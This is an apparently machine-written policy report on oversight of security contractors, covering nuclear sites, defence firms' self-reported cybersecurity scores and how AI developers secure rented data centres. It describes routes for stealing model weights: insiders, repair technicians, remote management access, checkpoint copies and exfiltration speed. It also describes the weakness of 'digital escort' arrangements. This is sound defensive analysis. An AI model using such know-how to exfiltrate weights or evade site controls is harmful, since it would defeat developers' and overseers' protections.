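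Legal protection also depends on enforcement. GAO reported in 2016 that the Department of Energy had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. Retaliation may be rare, or employees may not expect a complaint to succeed. The customer can make reporting safer by giving guards a direct line to the field office and keeping their names from the employer. It can also tell guards what happened after they reported a fault, because people stop reporting faults if they think nobody fixes them.

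### When relying on the contractor makes sense

Despite these failures, a customer cannot do without the contractor's own system. No field office could find 2,734 problems a year at one contractor, and the company's staff understand the equipment better than most visitors. Where a contractor does well, the government can drop duplicate inspections, which saves both sides money. A 2024 review by the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments found that contractors handled about three in four safety problems adequately, and that the ones they mishandled tended to be more complex or to be near misses. Contractors' systems therefore seem to deserve more trust on routine faults than on the faults that matter most.

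The field office can reasonably rely on the contractor if it regularly rechecks a random sample of the contractor's work, including problems ranked as minor. This need not take many people. If 39 percent of a contractor's serious findings were badly closed, as in the Hanford sample, ten random checks would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. If 5 percent were, a 95 percent chance would require 59 checks. At half a day each, those would take one person about six weeks.

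The customer can also use the sample to supply the missing definition of "effective". It could require that at least 95 percent of rechecked findings prove correct, and tie some of the fee to that rate. Paying for accuracy is safer than paying for a low number of problems, which a contractor can achieve by recording fewer of them. The customer should penalize the contractor little or not at all for faults it reports itself, because leniency encourages reporting, as it does with lost secrets.

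The customer and the contractor also need to rank problems on the same scale. Idaho's contractor used a five-level scale and the field office a three-level one. Hanford's field office introduced common ranks for all its contractors in 2022, after some resistance, and officials said this let them compare companies and spot trends. Above all, field staff need written authority to order a repair even when a substitute is in place. At a site that holds weapons material, they should keep testing the most important equipment themselves, no matter how well the contractor scores.

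### Warning signs

One sign of trouble visible in published evaluations and audits is that outsiders often find serious problems while the contractor's own reviews rarely do. A reader can check who found each of the last five serious problems at a site. If it was usually an auditor, a journalist or an intruder, the contractor's system is not working, even if it is rated highly.

A good security grade means more when it is based on tests by federal staff or headquarters inspectors than on the contractor's reports or a finished project. If the grade stays steady while the number of broken devices or temporary substitutes grows, that suggests the people awarding it are not looking at the equipment.

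Total staffing figures can be misleading, because an agency can reduce its vacancies by deciding that it needs fewer people. Two more informative measures are whether the jobs that involve walking the site are filled and how many planned inspections took place. The cleanup office's headquarters drew up no schedule for assessing its field offices from 2020 through 2023. It wrote schedules for 2024 and 2025 but carried out neither.

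## Scoring firms that store sensitive data

The companies that run weapons plants work on government land, where federal inspectors can see a broken camera for themselves. Thousands of other companies keep government secrets on their own premises, which officials may inspect only once in several years. Government inspectors review and rate the firms that hold classified information, while firms that hold sensitive but unclassified defence data mostly score themselves.

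### Reviews of cleared firms

A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, grants these clearances and checks whether companies should keep them. It covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts and oversees more than 12,500 facilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Its industrial security representatives examine how a firm controls people and documents, and its computer specialists inspect the systems that process classified data.

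After each review, the agency rates the firm superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory (DCSA, *Security Review & Rating Process*). Inspectors check compliance first. If they find no critical or systemic vulnerabilities and no other serious security issues, the firm is in "general conformity" and gets at least a satisfactory rating. The agency bases the rating on four categories: how well the firm follows the national rulebook, how much its managers support security, how aware its staff are of security, and how it works with the wider security community. In 2021 the agency replaced its numeric score with written criteria (DCSA, 2021). It brought back a numeric score in October 2024 to make the ratings more consistent.

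A poorly rated firm gets a deadline for repairs, set according to its rating, rather than a cut in its fee. If the problems are serious enough, DCSA can invalidate the firm's clearance, which stops it from taking on new classified work, or revoke the clearance, which ends its classified work altogether. The government can take these steps more easily against one of 12,500 facilities than against the only company running a uranium plant.

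Few firms come close to losing a clearance, because DCSA rates 99 percent of them in general conformity. Most may well be careful, but DCSA reviews them less often than the baseline in defence guidance, which is one review every 12 or 18 months. It completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025, some of them remotely, which is enough to reach each facility about once every 2.7 years. Long gaps matter less at the roughly 8,000 cleared facilities that keep nothing classified on site, because their staff use classified material at government offices or other companies.

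DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late. DCSA wants more inspectors, so it has a reason to stress this figure. But the figure may understate the effect of delay, because DCSA tries to postpone reviews of the firms it considers less risky. In 2023 it told its superiors that it could properly oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry. Its preferred option would have added 230 industrial security representatives and 164 computer specialists. By September 2025 the Pentagon office above DCSA had adopted none of the options it offered, citing a lack of data.

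Inspectors' findings included 1,032 open vulnerabilities in September 2025, of which 42 percent concerned written procedures or training and 11 percent concerned computer security. Firms may be weakest at paperwork, or paperwork may be the easiest thing to check. The agency also recorded 815 security violations that year, many of them spills of classified data onto unclassified systems. Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, which is a good sign, but nobody knows how many they did not report.

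### The 110-point score

Far more firms hold controlled unclassified information, such as the engineering drawings for a military part. Defence contracts oblige these firms to meet the 110 security requirements in Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since late 2020 firms have also had to post a score for how well they meet these requirements in a Department of Defense database. A firm starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it does not meet.

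| Points lost | Number of requirements | What could follow from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Attackers exploit the network or take data out of it |
| 3 | 14 | A specific and confined effect on security |
| 1 | 51 | A limited or indirect effect |

A firm that met none of these would lose 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 = 313 points, for the lowest possible score of −203. The remaining requirement, a written security plan for each system, has no point value because a firm without a plan cannot calculate a score. A firm that has partly met either of two five-point requirements, on encryption and on a second proof of identity at login, loses only 3 points for that requirement.

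Suppose a machine shop lets staff log in with a password alone (5 points) and never scans its computers for known flaws (5). It has not assessed its risks (3), its screens do not lock when idle (1), and it does not train staff to spot insider threats (1). Its score is:

110 − 5 − 5 − 3 − 1 − 1 = 95

A firm that meets 105 of the 110 requirements could score 95, yet a thief with one stolen password could still get in. Another firm could get the same score by failing 15 one-point requirements, and it would probably be much harder to break into. A customer therefore learns more from the list of unmet requirements than from the total score.

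### What firms said about themselves

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, a score that allowed for at most six unmet requirements. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company did not update its score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* gives these figures, and MORSECORP accepted responsibility for the facts as part of the settlement.

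The company had met only 22 percent of the requirements, or about 24 of the 110, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. It lost 252 points for the ones it missed, or nearly three points each. That is about the average for the whole list, so the company had not skipped only minor items. It had also let an outside provider host its email for more than four years without making sure that the provider met the required security standard.

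LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, reported a perfect cybersecurity score of 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it a score of −170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). The company paid $507,144 to settle the False Claims Act allegations without admitting liability. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* confirms the amount.

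Each of these firms came to notice through a lawsuit or a bad assessment, so they are not a random sample. Their cases show that a self-score can be wrong by 250 points or more for years, but not how many of the tens of thousands of posted scores are that far off. To estimate that, the government would have to assess a few hundred randomly chosen firms and compare the results with their posted scores. The nearest thing to a wider measure is a survey by CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, in which only 1 percent of defence contractors felt fully prepared for outside audits (Infosecurity Magazine's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (2026)).

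A firm could end up with an inflated score without intending fraud, because someone without much security training could interpret 50 requirements too generously. But MORSECORP kept its score of 104 in place for eleven months after its own consultant had corrected it, and only people inside the company or working for it knew about the correction.

### Paying insiders to sue

The False Claims Act gives those insiders a financial reason to report fraud. Under the Civil War-era law, anyone who knowingly bills the government on false terms owes three times the damage plus a penalty. A private person who knows of the fraud can file a sealed suit on the government's behalf and, if the case succeeds, receive between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a firm that represents whistleblowers.

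MORSECORP's head of security sued the company, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The whistleblower's share was $851,000. In November 2026 the space-suit maker ILC Dover and a sister company agreed to pay $13 million, the largest settlement of this kind so far, and their former director of security will receive $2.35 million. He alleged that the company had not addressed problems he raised internally. Whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases settled since the Justice Department began its cyber-fraud initiative in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026).

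This incentive can work before a breach, whereas the operator of Y-12 lost its award fee for security only after intruders got in. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover money from a firm that misreported its security, even if no one has attacked the firm. National Law Review's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that the government alleged no breach at LOGZONE.

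The penalty depends on the size of the contracts, though, while much of the cost of good security does not. LOGZONE's two Navy contracts were worth about $680,000 in total, according to 256 Today's *DOJ’s Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors*. The Small Business Administration estimates that compliance costs about $388,600 for a small firm that assesses itself. If LOGZONE had faced that cost and cared only about money, it would have complied only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 77 percent ($388,600 ÷ $507,144). At the same compliance cost, a 3 percent chance would have been enough for a firm that expected to pay $13 million, although a bigger firm would have more computers to secure. This calculation leaves out legal fees, lost customers and the risk that the government bars the firm from future contracts, all of which strengthen the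 incentive to be honest.

Small firms also have fewer insiders who could sue over a false score. In a ten-person firm, the owner may be the only one who knows the true score. LOGZONE's case came from a government assessment, and the settlement papers mention no insider.

A whistleblower's reward grows with the amount the firm has wrongly billed, which could tempt someone to delay reporting. The law limits this temptation by letting only the first person to file claim a share. Firms that come forward themselves can expect better terms. The Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* describes how the department gave credit for cooperation to Aero Turbine, a California aircraft contractor, and the private equity firm that settled alongside it. The same reasoning supports leniency toward a plant operator that reports its own lost secrets.

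### The certification programme

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, decided it could not rely on lawsuits. It introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and cut it from five levels to three the following year. The programme added few new security requirements for most firms, but it added assessors to check whether firms met the requirements.

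| Level | What the firm holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The firm, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The firm or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract |
| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified data | More than 130 | Government assessors, every three years |

At level 2, a firm can win a contract with a few gaps if it scores at least 88 points, almost all the gaps are one-point items, and it closes them within 180 days. The machine shop with 95 points would still fail, because it would first have to add a second login check, start scanning for flaws and assess its risks.

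The Department planned four phases. From 10 November 2025, firms had to assess themselves at level 1 or 2 before winning affected contracts. Outside assessors were to begin checking level 2 firms on 10 November 2026, with level 3 following in 2027 and the full programme in 2028. The Department expected about 80,000 firms to need an outside check.

The Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026 and ordered a 60-day review, as its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced. On 3 September it instructed contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from current contracts and open competitions (MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*). Firms must still meet the 110 requirements, post their scores and affirm them every year, and the government still assesses a few firms itself. The review's task force outlined short-term and medium-term changes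 in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force when a House subcommittee heard testimony from small contractors on 18 November.

Private customers have been slower than the government to relax certification requirements. Large contractors had begun asking their suppliers for certificates, and only 23.3 percent of those in a summer survey by the assessment firm Redspin said they were relaxing that demand (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026)). Redspin sells certification, and firms that had given up on it were probably less likely to answer.

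### Cost, independence and skilled attackers

Cost was the Department's main reason for the pause. It cited the Small Business Administration's estimate of $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told the House subcommittee that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). PreVeil, which sells security software to such firms, puts the assessor's own fee at $30,000 to $50,000.

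A firm that assesses itself still faces about two-thirds of the cost in the Small Business Administration's figure. That part covers meeting requirements the firm had already agreed to in its contracts, so suspending outside checks saves that money only for firms that do not comply. The remaining third is a real burden on a small company, and a shortage of assessors makes it worse. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that there were around 100 assessors, while experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands. If 80,000 firms each needed a certificate every three years, 100 assessment companies would each have to complete about 267 assessments a year, more than one every working day.

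Using government inspectors would not be a quick solution. DCSA's 329 field staff each complete about 14 reviews a year. At that pace, the Department would need some 1,900 inspectors for the unclassified firms, nearly six times as many as DCSA has in the field. This is a rough estimate because reviews of unclassified firms differ from DCSA's.

Protecting less data is a more promising way to save money. Lattie said the Department's task force had also concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information would do the most to reduce the number of firms facing these costs. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a machining company in Georgia, said this approach has limits, because a subcontractor that heat-treats a part needs the drawing, and an engineering drawing is unusable with half of it blacked out. Lattie and Dave Dimlich, who runs an IT reseller, proposed secure online systems where suppliers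 could work with sensitive files without building their own storage. Giddens thought this could help, but said machine shops would still need some printed drawings.

The second objection is that assessors may not be independent, because a firm hires and pays the company that certifies it. An assessor known for failing firms may get fewer clients. No case so far has proved that this has influenced an assessment. The whistleblower at ILC Dover also sued an accredited assessment company that had done work for the firm, but the Justice Department did not join that claim and the whistleblower dropped it.

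MORSECORP's paid consultant told it the truth, and ILC Dover's consultants told it that dozens of controls were missing. But those reports went only to the client, which had reason to want an accurate one. A certificate goes to the client's customer, so the client wants a pass. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, argues that there is no substitute for an outside check and that self-assessment has already failed. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the MORSECORP and LOGZONE scores support its claim about self-assessment. The Department could protect the assessors' honesty by choosing each firm's assessor itself, or by having its own staff repeat a random few assessments and strip accreditation from assessment companies whose results do not hold up.

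Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, raised the third objection in September 2026 when she said that compliance "doesn't equal security". She argued that an assessment records a firm's security at one moment, and that the programme did not address how to make a production line resilient. She is right that a perfect score is no guarantee, since a state intelligence service that buys an unknown software flaw could get past a firm that meets all 110 requirements. Level 3 adds more requirements for this reason. It is also unknown whether firms with high scores suffer fewer thefts, because the settlements concern false scores, not stolen data.

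This is a better argument for adding tests than for removing assessors. A firm that has met 22 percent of the requirements is open to attackers with little skill, and an assessor would notice. The Department could also pay specialists to try to break into a sample of firms that scored 110, much as GAO's investigators carried knives past guards. Self-scores, which the Department has kept, record a single moment, like assessments, and also depend on the firm's honesty.

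## Who secures the computing that holds AI models

A defence contractor that scores its own security at least controls its own offices and servers, but the companies that develop the most capable AI models often do not. They rent much of their computing, so their most valuable files are stored on another company's machines, sometimes in a third company's building with guards employed by a fourth.

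### How much computing developers rent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its prospectus shows how much a leading developer can depend on suppliers. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion under contracts that run into 2029. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's total orders for computing at roughly $800 billion.

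Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of it went on training, research and internal use rather than serving customers. Unreleased models and the methods for making them are therefore largely on suppliers' hardware. Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI are both suppliers and competitors, since they develop their own models. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and its security staff have to understand the protections built into each.

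OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, shows how many companies can be involved in one site. As the companies described it in 2024 and 2025, the energy firm Lancium provided the campus, Crusoe developed the buildings with money from the investment firm Blue Owl, and Oracle leased them and installed the servers that OpenAI uses. Google depends less on landlords because it owns many of its data centres, but an owner still needs guards, electricians and repair crews.

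### Who can touch what

A typical chain has six kinds of participant, although one company may fill several of the roles.

| Participant | What it can reach | What the contracts need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, code, training data and users' data | Which of its staff may enter the building |
| Cloud provider | Servers, storage, networks and the software that manages them | Whether its engineers can see data in use, and how soon they must report a breach |
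| Building owner | Doors, power and cooling | Whether the developer may inspect the site |
| Guard firm | Entrances, cameras and visitor records | Who tells the guards which rooms matter most |
| Maintenance technicians | Servers, drives and chips, by hand | Who watches them, and what happens to the parts they remove |
| Remote-support staff | Management systems, from another city or country | Where they work, and who checks what they do |

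Most of these contracts are confidential, so the last column lists what a contract has to cover, not known gaps in particular contracts. Gaps are likely, though, because each company usually has a contract only with the next one in the chain. The developer pays the cloud provider, the cloud provider pays the landlord, and the landlord may pay the guards. At Y-12, one government customer could give orders to both the operator and the guard firm. An AI developer may have no contract with the guard firm, and can inspect the building only if every contract in between allows it.

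Under what cloud companies usually call "shared responsibility", the provider secures the buildings and machines, and the customer secures whatever it runs on them. The hardest part to divide is the management layer underneath the customer's software. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, describes a small processor in each server that lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely, independently of the operating system the customer sees. Support staff abroad may therefore have deeper access to a server than on-site guards do.

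Repairs constantly bring in outsiders. In the largest AI data centres, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Developers protect long training runs against these failures by saving checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Frequent failures therefore mean more visits by technicians and more copies to guard.

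### What a thief could take

Model weights are far more expensive to produce than to use. RAND (2024), a research organisation, cited computing costs of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of output. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out that anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safety training that the developer added.

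Algorithms, meaning the methods that make training cheaper or models better, are harder to protect. The valuable part may be only a few lines of code. A later RAND study found that such insights are held in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design, which prosecutors said had been copied over about a year. The engineer was an employee, so hiring everyone directly would not have prevented the copying.

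Training data is partly public, but developers also buy data and pay people to write it. An attacker may want to secretly alter the training data, because corrupted data can make a model unreliable. Users' data includes whatever people type into a chatbot, such as medical questions or company plans. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' requests and the model's answers to detect attacks. The logs help the developer protect its weights, but they are also another collection of private conversations that the operator must protect.

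### Five levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the kind of attacker a system can probably stop. It also described the measures each level would need, including those for guarding the building.

| Level | Attacker | Guarding |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Whatever the cloud provider's data centre offers |
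| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets or make a moderate effort | Guards, entry only for authorised people, and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Guarded or locked at all times, with frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Stronger guarding than SL3, a detailed log of all access, and no devices near the equipment |
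| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | All the SL4 measures as a starting point |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much the attacking state cares about the target. SL4 should stop the kind of operation that leading states can run more than 100 times a year. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

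To build the levels, RAND's team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Experts helped the team rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker. The team generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the attack it blocks becomes feasible. Seven of the 38 methods involve physical access, three involve suppliers, and five involve recruiting, pressuring or planting people. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about these methods, so the ratings are least certain for the risks that guards, technicians and suppliers bring.

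### Where developers stand

Developers rarely publish evidence that would let an outsider assign them a level. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to prepare AI companies for the highest level, gave her own estimate based on her dealings with the companies. She thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind.

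A report that circulated in the White House in 2025 found that all the big new American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, concluded that these sites were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The people making these judgements generally want more spending on security, and the companies have had time to improve since.

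The technical evidence from 2026 is firmer. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips still lacked some of the protections SL5 requires, so a developer that relies on those chips cannot yet reach it, however good its guards are. The task force wants developers, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. It examined the simplest case, a data centre with one owner and one user, and rented computing adds further difficulties.

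### What the SL5 standard asks of outsiders

Three documents from 2026 describe how to protect these sites, and they treat outside staff very differently. The strictest is the SL5 standard, a first draft that the task force wrote with security staff from AI companies. Its roughly 40 controls are additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

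The standard requires the developer's network to be disconnected from all outside networks. Within it, weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only software the developer has tested and approved. Everything on the network must be in rooms built to a version of the US government's rules for its most sensitive intelligence. Staff are divided into five levels of trust, and only those at the highest level may enter these rooms unescorted. Two people from that level must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' technicians and employees one level down, needs a continuous escort, and staff must log everything the escorted person does.

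This rule could be expensive at a site where machines fail every day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre receives 20 two-hour repair visits a day and that two trusted employees watch each one. This would take 80 hours a day, or 560 hours a week, which is full-time work for 14 people. The developer would have to find people who can pass the strictest vetting and are willing to spend their days watching repairs.

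The standard also covers companies that the developer never deals with directly. Security terms in the main contract must pass down to subcontractors, and the developer should check suppliers four or five steps away. Outside engineers who work on critical parts also need a trust level. These rules address the gaps between contracts, but a developer can enforce them only if its supplier agrees. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models has consistently exceeded the computing it can get, and a customer short of computing is in a weak position to insist on inspecting its supplier's guards.

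Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can, and they leave open whether government help is necessary. Developers can ask applicants for a detailed personal history and interview their references, but they have no access to intelligence files. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that government clearances take too long for the industry and that many of its engineers are not US citizens.

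Another weakness is that the developer's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, certifies that the rooms meet the standard. The defence contractors who scored themselves too generously were also judging their own compliance. The draft requires someone to respond to an alarm within five minutes where sensitive material is in the open, but it does not specify who should employ the responders. At Y-12, the first guard took about 20 minutes to reach the intruders.

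The strongest protection against an untrustworthy contractor may be a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. The table assumes a two-terabyte model and a thief who uses the whole connection unnoticed.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
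| 100 megabits per second | About 2 days |
| 1 megabit per second | About 6 months |

Even the slowest connection could carry about 20,000 English words a second, so the model could still do a lot of useful work. The limit on connection speed holds even if a guard or a support engineer is dishonest, as long as nobody can tamper with the equipment that enforces it. It does little to protect algorithms, because a page of code would get through in a fraction of a second. It also means developers have to move large files between sites on encrypted drives, which adds couriers to the people they have to trust.

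### The NIST draft and the RAND design

NIST's draft, SP 800-239, is broader and less demanding. It describes a "Trust Dilemma" among three parties at a shared data centre, each with reason to distrust the other two. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator wants protection from malicious code that customers might run. The draft also lists contractors among the insiders who could steal or sabotage a model.

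A developer that rents computing from a competitor can protect its model partly through confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated while the machine works on it, so that even the operator cannot read it. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have described how to run a model this way, with the hardware proving what software it is running and the operator's access restricted. This gives the developer more assurance than a promise in a contract. But Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers' commercial security claims exclude physical attacks, so the developer still has to worry about who can handle the machines.

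The draft covers only the computing itself and assigns the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, and personnel to a separate effort. It includes little about guard firms and nothing about how a landlord should supervise repair crews.

The draft is voluntary, and NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reads it as dividing responsibility among operators, users and model owners, with more of it falling on operators. The firm adds that the final text may be written into government contracts, as earlier NIST publications were. SP 800-171, the source of the 110 requirements for defence contractors, became binding in that way. If the same happens here, the cloud provider could have the clearest duties in the chain, although the developer would lose the model if security failed.

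RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a third approach, which removes most of the people. Its facilities would run finished models but not train new ones. The system would be split into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components.

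In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) presented what appears to be an early version of the same idea. They started with the losses to prevent, then repeatedly cut every step and feature the facility could do without. The resulting design had special-purpose equipment with fixed software and no networking, few people on site, and tight limits on what could be brought in. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions.

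A data centre with fewer visitors needs fewer escorts, and one whose software never changes needs no remote support, but such a site would suit few customers. RAND recommends this design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that builders could start now with proven technology. The SL5 standard is meant to protect a working research company, which needs new code every day, so it has to allow more people in and rely on monitoring them.

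### Microsoft's digital escorts

An escort is useful only if they understand what the visitor is doing. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Department of Defense's cloud systems. Because the Department's rules kept foreigners away from sensitive data, the engineers sent instructions to "digital escorts", American workers with security clearances, who entered the commands for them.

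Many escorts knew far less about the software than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience, and one job advertisement offered pay starting at $18 an hour. An escort told ProPublica that the team trusted that the engineers' work was not malicious but could not really tell. The staffing company Insight Global supplied some of the escorts, so the Department relied partly on a subcontractor's employees to check work that only Microsoft's engineers fully understood.

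Microsoft replied that it followed government requirements, that the engineers had no direct access to customers' data, and that it trained the escorts and had other safeguards. ProPublica did not show that anyone in China had stolen or damaged anything, but an attack might have gone undetected, because the escorts who would have had to notice it were the weak point.

The arrangement ended within days of the report, after about a decade. Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the Department's systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of whether other suppliers did the same. In August ProPublica reported that the security plan Microsoft had given the Department mentioned escorted access but not China. Later that month the Department sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit. In September the Department changed its cloud rules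 to bar support staff in adversary countries, and in December Congress passed a ban into law.

The ban restricts where engineers can be located, but it does not ensure that an escort can recognise a harmful command. An engineer in an allied country could also be dishonest or have their password stolen. The SL5 standard could repeat the mistake, because its escort rule specifies how thoroughly the developer must vet the escort but sets no technical requirement. A developer could test its escorts covertly by having a trusted engineer occasionally request something harmless but forbidden, and recording how often the escort refuses.

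### What the law requires

Most AI risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are turning parts of it into law, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". This duty has applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026, 3 percent would be nearly $1 billion.

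The Act does not define "adequate". Under a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, each company must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. Stopping those attackers corresponds roughly to SL3.

The duty falls on the developer even where a landlord controls the building, so the developer has a reason to demand better terms from its suppliers. NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security, applies directly to cloud and data centre companies. They must manage their security risks, including those from their own suppliers, and report serious incidents. Together the two laws cover most of the supply chain, but they would affect a guard firm only through its contract.

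California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The state sets no minimum security standard, so a developer can comply by carrying out modest plans.

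A company must report the theft of weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A developer could lose a copy of its best model to a foreign government and have no duty under this provision to tell California. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic would spend on SpaceXAI's computing in about 14 minutes at $3.1 billion a month. The law also protects some employees who report serious dangers, and this protection may matter more than the fine.

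In June, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) still called for a single federal framework to replace a mix of state and sector rules.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Most of the evidence on contract security comes from nuclear weapons sites, and it applies least well to AI models when the threat is theft. A uranium plant can detect missing material by weighing its stock. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so a developer can't detect the theft by checking its inventory and has to catch the copy on its way out. Police may recover stolen uranium, but a developer can never be sure that it has recovered every copy of a model.

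Most attackers would also work from a distance. Only seven of the 38 methods on RAND's list require physical access. Someone who attacks over a network from another country takes little personal risk, so attempts are far more common than raids on weapons plants. A developer can also run tests cheaply and often. Together, the attempts and tests give it better evidence about everyday attackers than NNSA has about its guards. It learns less about the best attackers, because skilled state hackers often stay undetected for years, according to RAND.

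Ownership is also reversed. NNSA owns its sites, keeps a field office at or near them, and can replace the operator. An AI developer is often a tenant with no inspectors in the building, and it loses the building if it dismisses the landlord. It can move its files more easily than the government could move a uranium plant, but only if another supplier has spare computing capacity. Anthropic's use of several suppliers makes moving easier but gives it more places to protect.

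Many data centres also serve several customers at once, so strangers have good reasons to be there. Guards may mistake an intruder for one of them, as guards at Y-12 did when they assumed that the people hammering on the wall were maintenance workers. Searches and escorts that one tenant wants also inconvenience the others. Where a developer rents a whole campus, as OpenAI does at Abilene, the landlord can secure it more like a single-purpose plant.

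The comparison with weapons plants works better for sabotage. The American Security Project warns that data centres are becoming more attractive targets for physical attack, and someone who wants to destroy machines or cut their cooling can do it in person. Fences, alarms, repair deadlines and response times matter as they do at a weapons plant, and guards face the same problem of staying alert through years without an attack.

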